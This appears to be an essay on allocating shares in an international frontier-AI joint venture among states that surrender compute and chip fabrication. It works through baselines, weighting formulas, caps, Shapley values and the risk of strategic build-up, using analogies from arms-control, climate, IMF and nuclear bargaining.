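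### A frontier project that nobody has started

Hughes's rule gave credit for work in progress but not for the ability to build more, which suited Japan. Naval Gazing puts Japan's GDP at 18% of America's, far below the 60% of America's tonnage it was allowed, so setting the baseline by what each country could have built in an all-out race would have given Japan a much smaller fleet. But a commenter on the essay argues that Congress might well have refused to pay for such a race, even if the country could afford it.

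*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes a modern equivalent. Leicht estimates that American allies would need roughly $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier AI. The most likely members are the European Union, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join later. About $275–300 billion would go on roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them. Leicht says the numbers might be off by a lot, and accepts that some readers will take the plan as proof that the idea could never work.

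Three million Blackwell chips would be about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than six times what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. If the coalition received full credit for a project it had not begun, and the United States and China received credit for the compute their companies owned, the coalition would get 31% of the venture, the United States 64% and China 5%. China's share would be a sixth of the coalition's, even though China would be closing a working frontier programme and the coalition would be giving up only a proposal in an essay.

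The obvious correction is to multiply the project's size by the probability that it would have gone ahead:

credited capability = probability of building it × capability if built

If the probability were 10%, the coalition would get credit for 750,000 H100-equivalents and about 4% of the venture. The formula is reasonable, but negotiators have no good way to find the probability, since the coalition would say it was about to start and everyone else would point out that it had not.

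By joining the venture, the coalition's members would still give up the option of building their own replacement if American AI became too dangerous to depend on. Leicht's essay responds to such a case, in which the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading model, and cut off allies as a side effect. The option to build a replacement could be valuable even if the members never used it, as insurance can be.

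However, many states have some version of this option, and few could exercise it alone. Leicht thinks that no single government could fund the project. If Germany, France and Canada each claimed the whole of it, the formula would count the same 7.5 million H100-equivalents three times. Chips are also in short supply, so some of those the project bought would otherwise have gone to American companies. A forecast that adds the new chips to the coalition's total should therefore subtract some from the American total.

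It seems best to give renunciation shares only to states that had committed substantial money before the baseline date, for example by ordering chips they could not return. This differs from paying North Korea for its unfinished reactors, because construction of those had begun. States that could build frontier AI but have not started could receive a small fixed share for promising not to, like the countries in good standing in Forethought's plan. This would compensate them for giving up the option without anyone having to estimate what they might have done with it.

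### Paying for what would have happened

Forest agreements have had to deal with countries whose past record leaves them almost nothing to give up. Norway agreed to pay Guyana for keeping deforestation below a reference level. Guyana had cleared very little of its forest, so a reference level based on its own history would have left hardly any reduction to pay for. The two governments instead combined Guyana's low rate with the much higher average for developing countries. The resulting level was well above Guyana's recent deforestation rates, so Guyana could clear somewhat more forest than before and still be paid.

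The argument for this was that mining, logging and farming would put pressure on Guyana's forest, and that payment should come before the damage. The argument against it was that Norway might be paying for trees that nobody was going to cut down. Both arguments could be partly true.

The same method in an AI agreement would be very generous to small programmes. Suppose a state has 10 units of compute, may keep all of them, and belongs to a group whose average holding is 190. A baseline halfway between its own holding and the group average would be 100, so the state would be credited with giving up 90 units without switching off any chips. A state that had 100 units and closed 90 of them would receive the same number of shares.

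Under the Yasuní initiative, Ecuador offered to leave a large oil field beneath a national park untouched if other countries contributed about half of the income it expected to lose. The oil was there and had a price, so Ecuador's latent wealth was easier to measure and much less speculative than Leicht's project. Donors provided only a tiny fraction of the money, and the government abandoned the offer and let drilling begin.

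Donors had reasons to hold back even if the baseline was right. Any country could enjoy the benefits of an intact forest and a cooler climate while leaving others to pay, and donors could not be sure that a later government would keep the promise. But the forecast behind the offer was less certain than it looked, since Ecuadorians later voted in a referendum to stop drilling in the field without the compensation the offer had demanded. A state that says it will certainly build something unless others pay may be sincere and still be wrong about what its citizens will decide.

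Forecasts based on growth rates can be badly wrong, even though they look more objective. In the Federal Reserve's data, known Chinese capacity grew 4.4-fold in the year to July 2024, while American capacity tripled. If negotiators had projected both rates forward a year, they would have expected China to have 46% of the two countries' combined capacity by July 2025. The recorded figure was 20%. Using that forecast would have more than doubled China's stake in the venture, although missing data from China may account for part of the error.

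### Baselines in years still to come

The parties can avoid forecasting by choosing a future period and measuring what happens in it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against gases that destroy the ozone layer, used this method for developing countries. Richer countries counted their cuts in the main gases from a year before the treaty. Developing countries used little of these gases at the time, so the rules let them count from later years and gave their industries some room to grow.

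The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, refrigerant gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The baseline for most developing countries starts with their average HFC consumption in 2020–22, while a smaller group that includes India uses 2024–26. The formula then adds a fixed percentage of each country's earlier baseline for HCFCs, the older gases that HFCs were replacing. This is a good way to allow for latent demand because it uses a figure that governments could no longer change.

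Waiting also carries risks. The pandemic disrupted trade and construction in 2020–22, and some countries later argued that this had left their baselines too low. For others, high consumption in the baseline years would be hard to interpret, because the national total would look the same whether people were buying more air conditioners as they got richer or importers were stocking up to secure a larger allowance.

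A future baseline would be far more dangerous for AI. In the example of States A and B, waiting two years would raise B's share from 12.5% to 36.4%, but the two states would meanwhile increase their combined compute from 80 units to 440. The agreement would have encouraged the growth it was supposed to stop, even before counting any compute they built only to claim more shares. A high baseline in the venture would also give a state a larger share of the profits for as long as it held the equity, whereas under the ozone treaty it lets a country use more of a gas only temporarily, because the limits then fall in steps.

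The useful part of the Kigali formula is the fixed addition. An AI agreement could count the chips each state had running on a date before the negotiations became public, then add a set percentage for states with small programmes. With the baseline from two years ago, B would get 3.4% of the venture. If the parties reserved 10% of the equity for B and divided the other 90% by the formula, B would get about 13%, roughly what it would get by signing today. The parties would still have to negotiate the 10%, but neither state could increase it by building more.

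## Turning measurements into shares

Once the parties agree on what to count and from which date, they must turn several measurements into one percentage for each state. Most of the arithmetic is simple. It is harder to decide how much a chip factory counts compared with a chip, and to make sure that the state with the most to give up gets a large enough share to join.

### The calculation in order

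Suppose States A, B and C agree to measure compute in H100-equivalents, and fabrication in the number of H100-equivalents their plants can make each year. Each state may keep 100,000 H100-equivalents and go on making 50,000 a year. They start by subtracting these permitted levels from the baselines.

| State | Compute baseline | Compute given up | Fabrication baseline | Fabrication given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
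| A | 820,000 | 720,000 (72%) | 100,000 a year | 50,000 a year (10%) |
| B | 200,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 150,000 a year | 100,000 a year (20%) |
| C | 280,000 | 180,000 (18%) | 400,000 a year | 350,000 a year (70%) |

The percentages come from normalisation, which means dividing each amount by the total that all the members give up. The parties need this step because a stock of chips and a rate of production have different units. They then choose a weight *w* for compute, which leaves 1 − *w* for fabrication:

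key_i = *w* × (*i*'s percentage of compute given up) + (1 − *w*) × (*i*'s percentage of fabrication given up)

With equal weights, A gets 41%, B gets 15% and C gets 44%. If compute is weighted 80% and fabrication 20%, A gets 59.6%, B gets 12% and C gets 28.4%.

The parties may then adjust these results with caps and floors. Finally, they decide how much of the venture's equity the key should divide. If that fraction is *e*, and the venture allocates the rest in some other way, such as by selling it, then

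share_i = *e* × key_i + (1 − *e*) × (*i*'s percentage of the rest)

Suppose the key divides half the equity, using the 80/20 weights, and each state buys a third of the other half. A then owns about 46% of the venture, B 23% and C 31%.

Normalisation can give a state a large share for a small sacrifice. If C were the only state to close any plants, it would receive the whole 20% that the key reserves for fabrication, even if it gave up only 1,000 H100-equivalents a year. The parties could avoid this by dropping any measure for which the total given up is below an agreed minimum.

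### Why the parties have to negotiate the weights

Each percentage point of weight moved from fabrication to compute adds 0.62 points to A's share and takes 0.52 from C's and 0.10 from B's. A gets more than C when compute's weight is above about 53%. B and C would both get their largest shares if only fabrication counted, so they could outvote A on the weights, but A would then get 10% and would presumably withdraw.

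If the parties convert everything into chips, they still have to choose weights, because they must decide how many years of chip production to count. If they count one year, A gets 51% and C gets 35%. If they count four years, roughly how long a chip remains useful for frontier work, A gets 31% and C gets 53%.

An engineer can estimate how many chips a plant would make in four years. But the parties must also decide whether to compensate a state as much for those future chips as for chips that could train a model tomorrow. That depends on how long they expect the agreement to last and how soon they think AI could become dangerous. They can disagree about both even if they accept the same engineering estimates.

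The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has a similar problem. Each member's quota determines how much money it must provide and most of its voting power. The IMF's *Quota Formula Review* (2012) sets out the formula that members agreed in 2008 to guide these quotas:

calculated quota share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

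Each variable is the country's percentage of the world total. Openness covers payments to and from other countries, variability is how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves include foreign currency and gold. The IMF then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

The review calls the formula a "difficult compromise". The GDP figure is a blend of two measures, and the review describes their weights as "a matter for judgment". On the data then available, using GDP alone would have raised the American share from 16.1% to 20.9% and cut Singapore's from 1.2% to 0.4%. In 2000, a group of outside experts recommended a formula with just two variables, but members could not agree on any change until 2008.

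Members don't follow the formula very closely either. They used it to allocate only 60% of the quota increase they agreed in 2010. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques) calculates that applying it strictly to all quotas would raise China's share of votes from 6.08% to 13.84% and cut America's to 13.99%. America now has about 16.5%, enough to block decisions that need an 85% majority, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. *A Challenging Imperative* considers the loss of that veto a non-starter in current negotiations. The IMF (2026) acknowledged in April that members disagree about whether the formula still meets its own principles, and said they had agreed to work on a new one.

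IMF members can tolerate an unpopular formula because the old quotas remain in force until members agree on new ones. States founding an AI venture would have no old shares to fall back on, so they would need to agree on the weights before starting.

### Caps, floors and square roots

With the 80/20 weights, A would get a majority of the shares the key divides. The other members might insist on a cap, as Intelsat's members did when they limited American votes to 40%. If the venture caps A at 50% and divides the excess between B and C in proportion to their own results, B gets 14.9% and C gets 35.1%.

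Capping one state's share can push another's over the cap. With a 40% cap, C's share would rise to about 42%, so the parties would have to apply the cap again and give C's excess to B. B would end up with 20%, up from its original 12%.

A minimum share helps the smallest members. If B must receive at least 15%, and the others divide the remaining 85% in proportion to their results, A gets 57.6% and C gets 27.4%. The IMF does something similar by giving every country the same number of basic votes, as Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* explains. IMF staff have also discussed dilution limits, which would cap how much of its share a member can lose. The venture's founders might want that protection when later members join.

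The exponent of 0.95 in the IMF formula compresses the differences between countries. In general, the parties can raise each result to a power *k* below 1 and rescale:

compressed key_i = key_i^*k* / (sum of all key^*k*)

With the IMF's exponent, A's share falls only from 59.6% to 58.4%. A square-root rule, where *k* is 0.5, has a much larger effect and gives A 47%, B 21% and C 32%. But it also gives states a larger combined share if they join separately. If A were two states, each with 29.8%, they would get 55% between them. The European Union would therefore get a larger share as 27 members than as one, so the parties would have to define a member before applying the rule.

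They also need to decide whether a cap applies only to the shares allocated by the key or to everything a state owns. Suppose the key divides half the equity and the cap limits A to 50% of that half. A gets 25% of the venture from the key, but if it buys 60% of the other half, it will own 55% in total. A cap intended to prevent one state from controlling the venture should apply to each state's total votes.

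### When one input is useless without another

A weighted sum lets a state make up for a lack of factories with more chips, which can be misleading if neither is worth much without the other. Now suppose A and C have only chips and B has the only factories. A and C need B's factories to replace their chips, which soon become obsolete, and B needs somebody to use the chips it makes.

A and B together can run a venture worth 100, while C and B can run one worth 60. A venture with all three is also worth 100, because B's factories can supply only one large programme and A's is better. Every other group is worth nothing. If A has 100,000 chips and C has 60,000, the 80/20 weights give A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. C gets more than B, even though A and B would lose nothing if C left and no group can produce anything without B.

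The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, accounts for how the inputs work together. It assumes that players join a group one at a time in a random order. Each player's marginal contribution is the amount it adds to the group's worth when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of those contributions over every possible order, of which there are six for three states.

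| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **30** | **60** | **10** |

B gets the most because it has no substitute. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives a simpler example with gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. If one person has a left glove and two others have a right glove each, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the others get about 17 cents each.

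Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. The value divides everything the whole group can earn. It treats players equally if they contribute the same amount to every group, and gives nothing to a player who never contributes anything. When two games are combined, it gives each player the sum of its values in the separate games. Serrano points out that this last condition is mainly a mathematical convenience, but the other three would be reasonable principles for a treaty.

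An equal-weight sum gives exactly the same shares as the Shapley value when a group's output is proportional to its percentage of compute multiplied by its percentage of fabrication. In the original example, those shares are 41% for A, 15% for B and 44% for C.

Shapley also works out the weights for a farm with two inputs, land and labour, and many small owners. If compute replaces land and fabrication replaces labour, the 80/20 weights are about right when doubling fabrication raises output by only 19%. A reliable estimate of how AI output depends on compute and fabrication would narrow the disagreement over weights. Nobody has one, and the parties would still have to agree to base shares on contributions to output instead of capability given up.

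The Shapley value does not guarantee that the group will stay together. In the table, A and B get 90 between them, but they could earn 100 by leaving C out. Economists call a division stable if no group of members could do better alone, and they call the set of stable divisions the core. In this example, every division in the core gives C nothing and B at least 60, because B and C could earn 60 together without A.

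This assumes that C would not harm the venture if left out. Suppose instead that C would run a rival programme that reduced the worth of A and B's venture from 100 to 80. The Shapley values would then be about 27 for A, 57 for B and 17 for C. A and B would together get about 83, more than the 80 they could earn without C, so they would have no reason to exclude it.

Using the Shapley value for a real venture would require estimating what every possible group of states could achieve. Three states can form seven groups, and ten can form 1,023. Negotiators could more easily use it to check whether a weighted formula gives far too small a share to a state that the venture cannot do without.

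### Whether the share is large enough to join

A formula can divide the whole venture and still give some state too little to bring it in. A self-interested state joins only if

share × venture's value + safety gain ≥ what it expects from keeping its programme

The safety gain is what the state thinks it is worth to reduce the risk of an AI accident or a war over AI. Rearranging gives the smallest share that it would accept:

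minimum share = (expected value of keeping its programme − safety gain) / venture's value

The payoff a state expects from keeping its programme depends on whether the others will stop without it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a game in which a leader and a follower each prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do best by advancing while the other pauses. Suppose the venture is worth 100 and the safety gain is 10. A state that expects 45 from a race needs 35% of the venture. If it expects the others to stop anyway, and thinks it could then earn 80 by continuing, it needs 70%.

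Climate negotiators call this problem free riding. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) report in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* that in the early models, only two or three countries typically join an agreement without extra incentives. The standard methods of cooperative game theory, including the Shapley value, assume that everyone joins. An AI agreement could reduce free riding by taking effect only when every state with a large programme has signed, because a state that refused could then expect only an AI race.

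*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a small model of the decision to enter a treaty. It sets the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. The leading state stays out if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning > 1

If winning is worth 1.5, cooperation is worth 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the leader stays out of the venture when its chance of winning is above 74%. With an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than cooperation. If the leader put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, racing would be worth 0.96 and the leader would join.

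The paper notes that the laggard could also offer concessions to make cooperation more attractive. Equity is one such concession. Suppose a value of 1 corresponds to owning half the venture, and every additional percentage point is worth the same to the leader. With the original 10% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of winning, the leader would need 54% of the venture to join if winning is worth 1.5, and 72% if winning is worth 2. If winning is worth 3, it would need 108%, so no division of the equity would persuade it to join.

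According to the paper, 1.5 is a reasonable upper limit, but a state that always wanted more territory and resources might value winning at between 2 and 10. The paper also includes the caveat that states would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. Allowing for this would make racing somewhat more attractive than it is in the model.

### Why proportional shares may not satisfy the leader

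The renunciation key assumes that a state with twice the capability needs twice the compensation. This is wrong if a modest lead in capability brings most of the benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that states' incentives to enter an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next most capable state.

In the 80/20 result, A gives up 59.6% of the capability, B 12% and C 28.4%. If each state's chance of winning a race is proportional to the square of its percentage, A has a 79% chance, B 3% and C 18%. If the prize is worth 100 and there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe destroys it, the race is worth 71 to A, 3 to B and 16 to C.

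If the venture is also worth 100, and the states put no extra value on safety, A needs at least 71% but gets only 59.6% under the key. B and C get far more than they need. The three minimums add up to 90%, so all three would accept some division, but the key doesn't produce it.

The parties could give each state its minimum and use the key only for the remaining 10%. A would get 77%, B 4% and C 19%. All three would do better than in a race, but they would have to agree on each state's chance of winning, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

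The key can also give the leader too large a share. If a state's chance of winning were proportional to the square root of its capability, A's chance would be 47% and a race would be worth only 42 to it. A state that fears AI enough might not need any payment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a two-state model to find how high the costs of racing must be before pausing is in a state's own interest.

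If A has the 79% chance of winning but also values the extra safety at 15, it needs 71 − 15 = 56% of the venture. The table assumes that the key divides all the equity.

| Rule | A | B | C | Does A join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 59.6% | 12% | 28.4% | Yes |
| Floor of 15% for B | 57.6% | 15% | 27.4% | Yes |
| IMF compression | 58.4% | 12.7% | 28.9% | Yes |
| Cap of 50% | 50% | 14.9% | 35.1% | No |
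| Square-root rule | 47% | 21% | 32% | No |

B and C might prefer the square-root rule because it gives them larger shares, but if A refuses to join, the venture will be worth much less. They would do better to accept A's majority, unless they expect A to use it against them.

A more valuable venture makes a cap easier to accept. If the venture were worth 120, perhaps because the states no longer duplicated each other's work, A would need only about 47%. A would then accept the 50% cap and be almost indifferent to the square-root rule.

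This treats the shares as money. If they also carry votes and a simple majority decides, A could block any proposal with 50% of the votes, but B and C could outvote A if it had 47%. The parties could cap A's votes at 50% and leave its profit rights at 59.6%. That would probably be enough for a state that wanted the income, but a state that valued winning mainly for the control it brings might still refuse.

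## Why paying by the amount surrendered encourages build-up

The calculations so far took each state's capability as given, but states that know the formula before the count can build more, or appear to have more, to receive shares for giving it up. Importers of refrigerant gases could do something similar by stocking up during the baseline years. In an AI agreement, this strategic build-up would waste money and produce more of the capability that the parties wanted to limit.

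### How much states would spend

Suppose added capability has no use except to earn shares, each unit costs 1 to build, and the venture is worth *V*. A state that builds *x_i* units gets

gain_i = *V* × *x_i* / (sum of all *x*) − *x_i*

Economists call this a Tullock contest. Contestants spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its fraction of the total spending. As Corchón explains in *The theory of contests*, the same formula applies when contestants split the prize in proportion to their spending, as the states would here in proportion to the capability they give up.

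Each state keeps building until one more unit earns exactly what it costs:

*V* × (what the others build) / (sum of all *x*)² = 1

If *n* equal states each build *x*, the others build (*n* − 1)*x* and the sum is *nx*, so

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

If the venture is worth 100, two states spend 25 each, or half its value in total. They end up with equal shares, which they could have had by building one unit each. But neither has a reason to stop that early. When both have built 10 units, another unit raises a state's share from 50% to 52.4%, a gain of 2.4 for a cost of 1. Five states spend 16 each, or 80 in total, so each has a share worth 20 but a net gain of only 4.

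A more valuable venture also attracts more builders. If a state could earn 4 by doing something else, five states would enter the contest for a venture worth 100. If the venture were worth 400, ten would enter, and together they would spend 360 competing for it.

Other uses for the capability make the build-up larger. Suppose each state can recover half the cost of its chips by renting them out before the count. Two states then build 50 units each instead of 25, and lose the same amount of money as before. The loss is also the same if the venture, rather than the states, recovers half the cost by using the chips. The venture is then worth 150, but the states have spent 100 on chips.

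States build up less if the key divides only part of the equity. If it divides 20% of a venture worth 100, the prize is 20, and two states spend 5 each on build-up.

Waste is also lower when each additional unit costs more than the last. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the fraction of the prize that *n* equal contestants waste as (1/γ) × (*n* − 1)/*n*, where γ measures how steeply costs rise. If every unit costs the same, γ is 1 and two states waste half the prize. If total cost rises with the square of the amount built, γ is 2 and they waste a quarter. States rushing to buy scarce chips would probably face rising prices, although part of what they paid would be extra profit for chipmakers.

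Real contests may also be less wasteful than the model predicts. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, recount that Tullock saw less spending than the theory predicted for the stakes involved. He thought one reason was that groups often compete for benefits their members share, which tempts each member to let the others pay. An AI venture would have a related obstacle to build-up, because private companies own most of the chips but governments would receive the shares. A government would have to subsidise its companies, or promise them part of the proceeds, before they built anything extra.

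### Which states have the most reason to build

In the previous section's example, State A gave up 72% of the compute, B 10% and C 18%. If those are holdings of 72, 10 and 18 units, one more unit affects each state differently.

| State | Share now | Share with one more unit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 72.28% | 0.28 |
| B | 10% | 10.89% | 0.89 |
| C | 18% | 18.81% | 0.81 |

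B gains three times as much as A from building a new unit because the builder's added share comes from the other members. Members other than B hold 90% of the venture, while members other than A hold only 28%.

The difference is even larger between the United States and China. If the world had 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the five largest American owners and all Chinese companies together held about 16.8 million. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, buying one more H100 would earn China shares worth more than the chip if China valued the whole venture at more than about $560 billion. For the United States, the threshold would be about $7.5 trillion. Including the cost of data centres and power would raise both thresholds.

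In the model, at a value of $2 trillion, China keeps building until it holds about 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the American companies hold. China could not buy nearly that many under current export controls, but the calculation shows how little the original 7% would matter if states had enough time and chips.

How cheaply each state can build matters more in the long run. Suppose two states start with very little, and one pays 1.5 times as much for chips as the other, the low end of the premium that Chinese buyers have paid for some smuggled chips. By Corchón's formula, the state paying more still ends up with 40% of the venture. A state facing two rivals with equal costs drops out only if its own costs are at least double theirs.

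### Compensation that encourages investment

Governments that take private land for roads face a version of this problem. Suppose a house costs 60 to build and would be worth 100, but there is a 50% chance that a road will soon replace it. On average the house will be worth 50, so building it is a waste, and an owner who expects no compensation will not build. But if the owner expects the government to pay the full 100 for the house if it takes the land, they will build, because they gain 40 whether or not the road comes. There is then a 50% chance that the government will pay for the house and demolish it.

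*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) concluded that paying no compensation is efficient, and paying full compensation is not, when the decision to take land does not depend on how the owner uses it. When owners can influence that decision, neither rule is generally efficient.

States can influence whether others want to buy them out, since a large AI programme worries other states more than a small one. Paying states nothing is unrealistic, because the other members can't take a state's data centres without its consent. The renunciation key might encourage even more waste than full compensation for land, because a state could get valuable shares for chips it had no other reason to buy, whereas a landowner gets nothing for a worthless shed.

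Not all economists accept the result for land. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, finds that the compensation rule does not affect investment in a model where landowners also authorise how much land the government acquires. His finding seems unlikely to apply to an AI venture, because a state that builds more gains at the other members' expense.

### Positioning before talks

Replacing the formula with bargaining over shares would not remove the incentive either. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, model two regions that will negotiate over emissions later but choose their own policies now. A region that adopts lax policies now makes its later cuts more expensive, so it would pollute more if the talks failed. Both regions know this, which affects the deal they reach.

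In a simplified AI version, suppose two states could earn 100 together from a joint venture, or 30 each if talks fail. They divide the surplus of 40 equally and get 50 each. Then suppose A expands its programme and B's payoff without a deal falls to 20, perhaps because an accident has become more likely. The surplus rises to 50, so A gets 30 + 25 = 55. Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship, and it is most profitable for a state with a lot of bargaining power. If A received 90% of the surplus, it would gain 9 from the same expansion instead of 5.

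A state with little bargaining power has a different reason to build. Its payoff depends mostly on how well it would do without a deal, so it prepares for the talks to fail. If it gets only a tenth of the surplus, for example, it initially receives 34. Raising its payoff without a deal from 30 to 40 would increase that to 43.

In the model, delaying an agreement always leads to higher later emissions than agreeing immediately, and in some examples it leads to more pollution than if the regions never negotiated. This assumes that the regions know talks are coming and can't yet sign a binding deal, which fairly describes the United States and China on AI. But payments in the model are set by bargaining, so it can't be used to estimate how much worse a formula would make things.

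Beccherle and Tirole advise countries that can't yet agree on an ambitious treaty to at least limit the pollution permits they issue today for use in later years. An AI counterpart might be a temporary limit on large chip orders for future delivery. Governments could agree to it before deciding how to divide ownership of the venture.

A deal can also encourage states to build by making the consequences of building less severe. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two states that secretly decide whether to arm and then negotiate over a disputed prize. If, for example, each arms with 60% probability and they fight only if both have armed, the chance of war is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

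If direct talks then help some armed pairs avoid war, arming becomes more attractive. More states arm until an armed state again has a 60% chance of fighting. If each state arms with 68% probability, the overall chance of war is 0.68 × 0.6, or about 41%. The talks reduce the risk in any given dispute but increase it overall. Meirowitz and colleagues prove this when the cost of arming is neither very low nor very high.

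A mediator can avoid the problem. Each state reports its strength to her in private, and she proposes a settlement that doesn't always reveal whether the other side is weak. This lets her offer less to strong states, which reduces the reward for arming. She needs neither money nor the power to enforce the settlement.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the model depends on secrecy while a state seeking shares wants inspectors to see what it has built. The paper leaves open whether inspections would increase or reduce arming. Still, an AI venture that reliably bought out dangerous programmes would also make it less risky to start one. A confidential mediator might help the parties agree on fixed shares, but the renunciation key requires figures that every member can check.

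### Paying states before they build

The opposing case comes from research on nuclear weapons. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) studies deals in which one state makes concessions to keep another from building a bomb. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 each year. The weaker one gets 30 now and would get 50 with nuclear weapons, but building them would cost it the equivalent of 12 a year. That would leave it with 38, so it does better to accept a lasting offer of 42. Its rival keeps 58 instead of 50, and neither state spends the 12 on weapons.

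The deal lasts because the weaker state can start building if the payments stop. That state needs no payment if building is too expensive to be worthwhile, or if it expects an attack as soon as it tries. Spaniel finds that immediate concessions work when neither condition holds. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) lists Libya, South Korea and Australia as successes, but notes that an early version of the model left out secret building.

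These results are consistent with the contest model. In Spaniel's model, the payment depends on what a state could build, so the state can collect it without building anything, whereas the renunciation key requires it to build first. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) similarly argues for offering American allies and partners tailored incentives to give up their latent nuclear capability.

Early offers can also fail, for two reasons Spaniel gives in *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016). A state that expects to lose the ability to build will doubt that its rival will keep paying afterwards, so it may build while it can. The rival may also offer too little because it doesn't know how capable the state is or what it has already built. Tighter export controls could create the first problem by making China expect to lose the ability to build, even if they also made an AI programme more expensive.

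Yet Spaniel also finds that higher building costs often benefit both sides. When building is cheap, a state can demand so much that its rival no longer wants a deal. In the example, raising the annual cost from 12 to 16 would reduce the smallest acceptable offer from 38 to 34 and leave more room for agreement.

### Changing the formula

The most direct remedy is to count only the capability states had on a past date. If everyone believes the parties will keep to that date, no state will expect to earn shares by building more. States would still have the reasons to build that Beccherle and Tirole describe, because a larger programme would improve their position in talks on matters other than shares.

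Averaging holdings over several years discourages build-up by giving weight to old holdings, so it does little when these are small compared with the value of the venture. Suppose two states each have 5 units at the first two annual counts and can build more before the third. Each unit costs 1, and the venture is worth 100. If only the last count matters, each state builds 20 more units. If the parties average all three counts, each builds 10 more. But if the states start with 1 unit each, averaging reduces the build-up only from 24 units each to 22.

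Capping shares can move the incentive to build from one state to another. If A's share can't exceed 50% in the example with holdings of 72, 10 and 18, A gains nothing by building. But B and C then split the other 50% in proportion to their holdings, so one more unit raises B's share by 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.89 without the cap.

Capping the growth that earns credit would be better. If growth above 10% earns no credit, the states can get credit for at most 7.2, 1 and 1.8 added units. If each builds up to its cap, their shares stay the same and 10 units are wasted. The cap would have to apply to all growth since a fixed date, because an annual cap would renew the incentive to build up every year.

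A flat component weakens the incentive to build up because it gives states part of the equity regardless of how much they surrender, and only the rest is divided according to the key. Raising the surrendered amounts to a power below 1, as the square-root rule does, also weakens the incentive. In Corchón's model, spending falls in proportion to the power. The table shows two equal states with a venture worth 100, no earlier holdings and a building cost of 1 per unit.

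| Rule | Spending by each state | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Key divides all the equity | 25 | 50 |
| The same, with the IMF's power of 0.95 | 23.75 | 47.5 |
| The same, with a square-root rule | 12.5 | 25 |
| Key divides 20%, with 80% flat | 5 | 10 |

Rules that discourage building may also drive away the leader. In the previous section, A needed at least 56% of the venture to join and would get 59.6% from the key. If the parties split 80% equally among the three states and used the key for the rest, A would get only 38.6%. They could instead divide the 80% into unequal fixed shares, for instance by giving A 60% of it. Once the parties have agreed on a fixed share, a state can't increase it by building, though it may build during negotiations to improve its position.

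The parties could also make the shares given for each unit worth less than the unit costs to build. For the United States and China, this would mean using the key to allocate no more than about $560 billion of equity, which is 28% of a venture worth $2 trillion and less than 6% of one worth $10 trillion. A government might accept such a low price for old chips, since it can't recover what they cost, but it is less likely to accept it for giving up the whole programme.

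A bonus for joining early reduces the incentive to wait. Suppose A and C sign and stop building, while B waits a year and increases its holding from 10 units to 15, at a cost equal to 2% of the venture. B's share rises from 10% to 14.3%, so it gains 2.3 points after the building cost. Now suppose each state that signs at once gets 3% of the venture, and the key divides the rest. B gets 12.1% if it signs at once. If it waits, it gets 13.4%, or 11.4% after the building cost.

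The bonus also reduces A's equity share from 72% to 68.5% if everyone signs at once. Even without the bonus, B would have no reason to wait if the other members could convince it that they would never pay for the five new units.

### Why a cut-off date may not hold

Members may find it hard to keep that promise once a latecomer has built something dangerous. Suppose, measuring in units of 1% of the venture, that State D spends 8 on building a programme after the cut-off date. The programme is worth only 4 to D, but it would cost the members 20 in lost profits and added risk. The members gain by buying D out for anything less than 20, and D gains by accepting anything above 4. If they settle on the midpoint, D gets 12 and is 4 better off than if it had never built the programme.

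The members would like D to believe that they will refuse, because D would then expect to lose 4 and would not build. But D can work out in advance that once the programme exists, the members lose 20 if they refuse and 12 if they pay, whatever date the treaty sets.

Bas and Coe find a similar pattern in nuclear bargaining in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). In their theory, deals are most likely either early, when a weapons programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, even though the others can enforce it by threatening immediate conflict. A state that expects the late offer will therefore refuse the early one and keep building. They found support for their predictions in the record of past nuclear deals.

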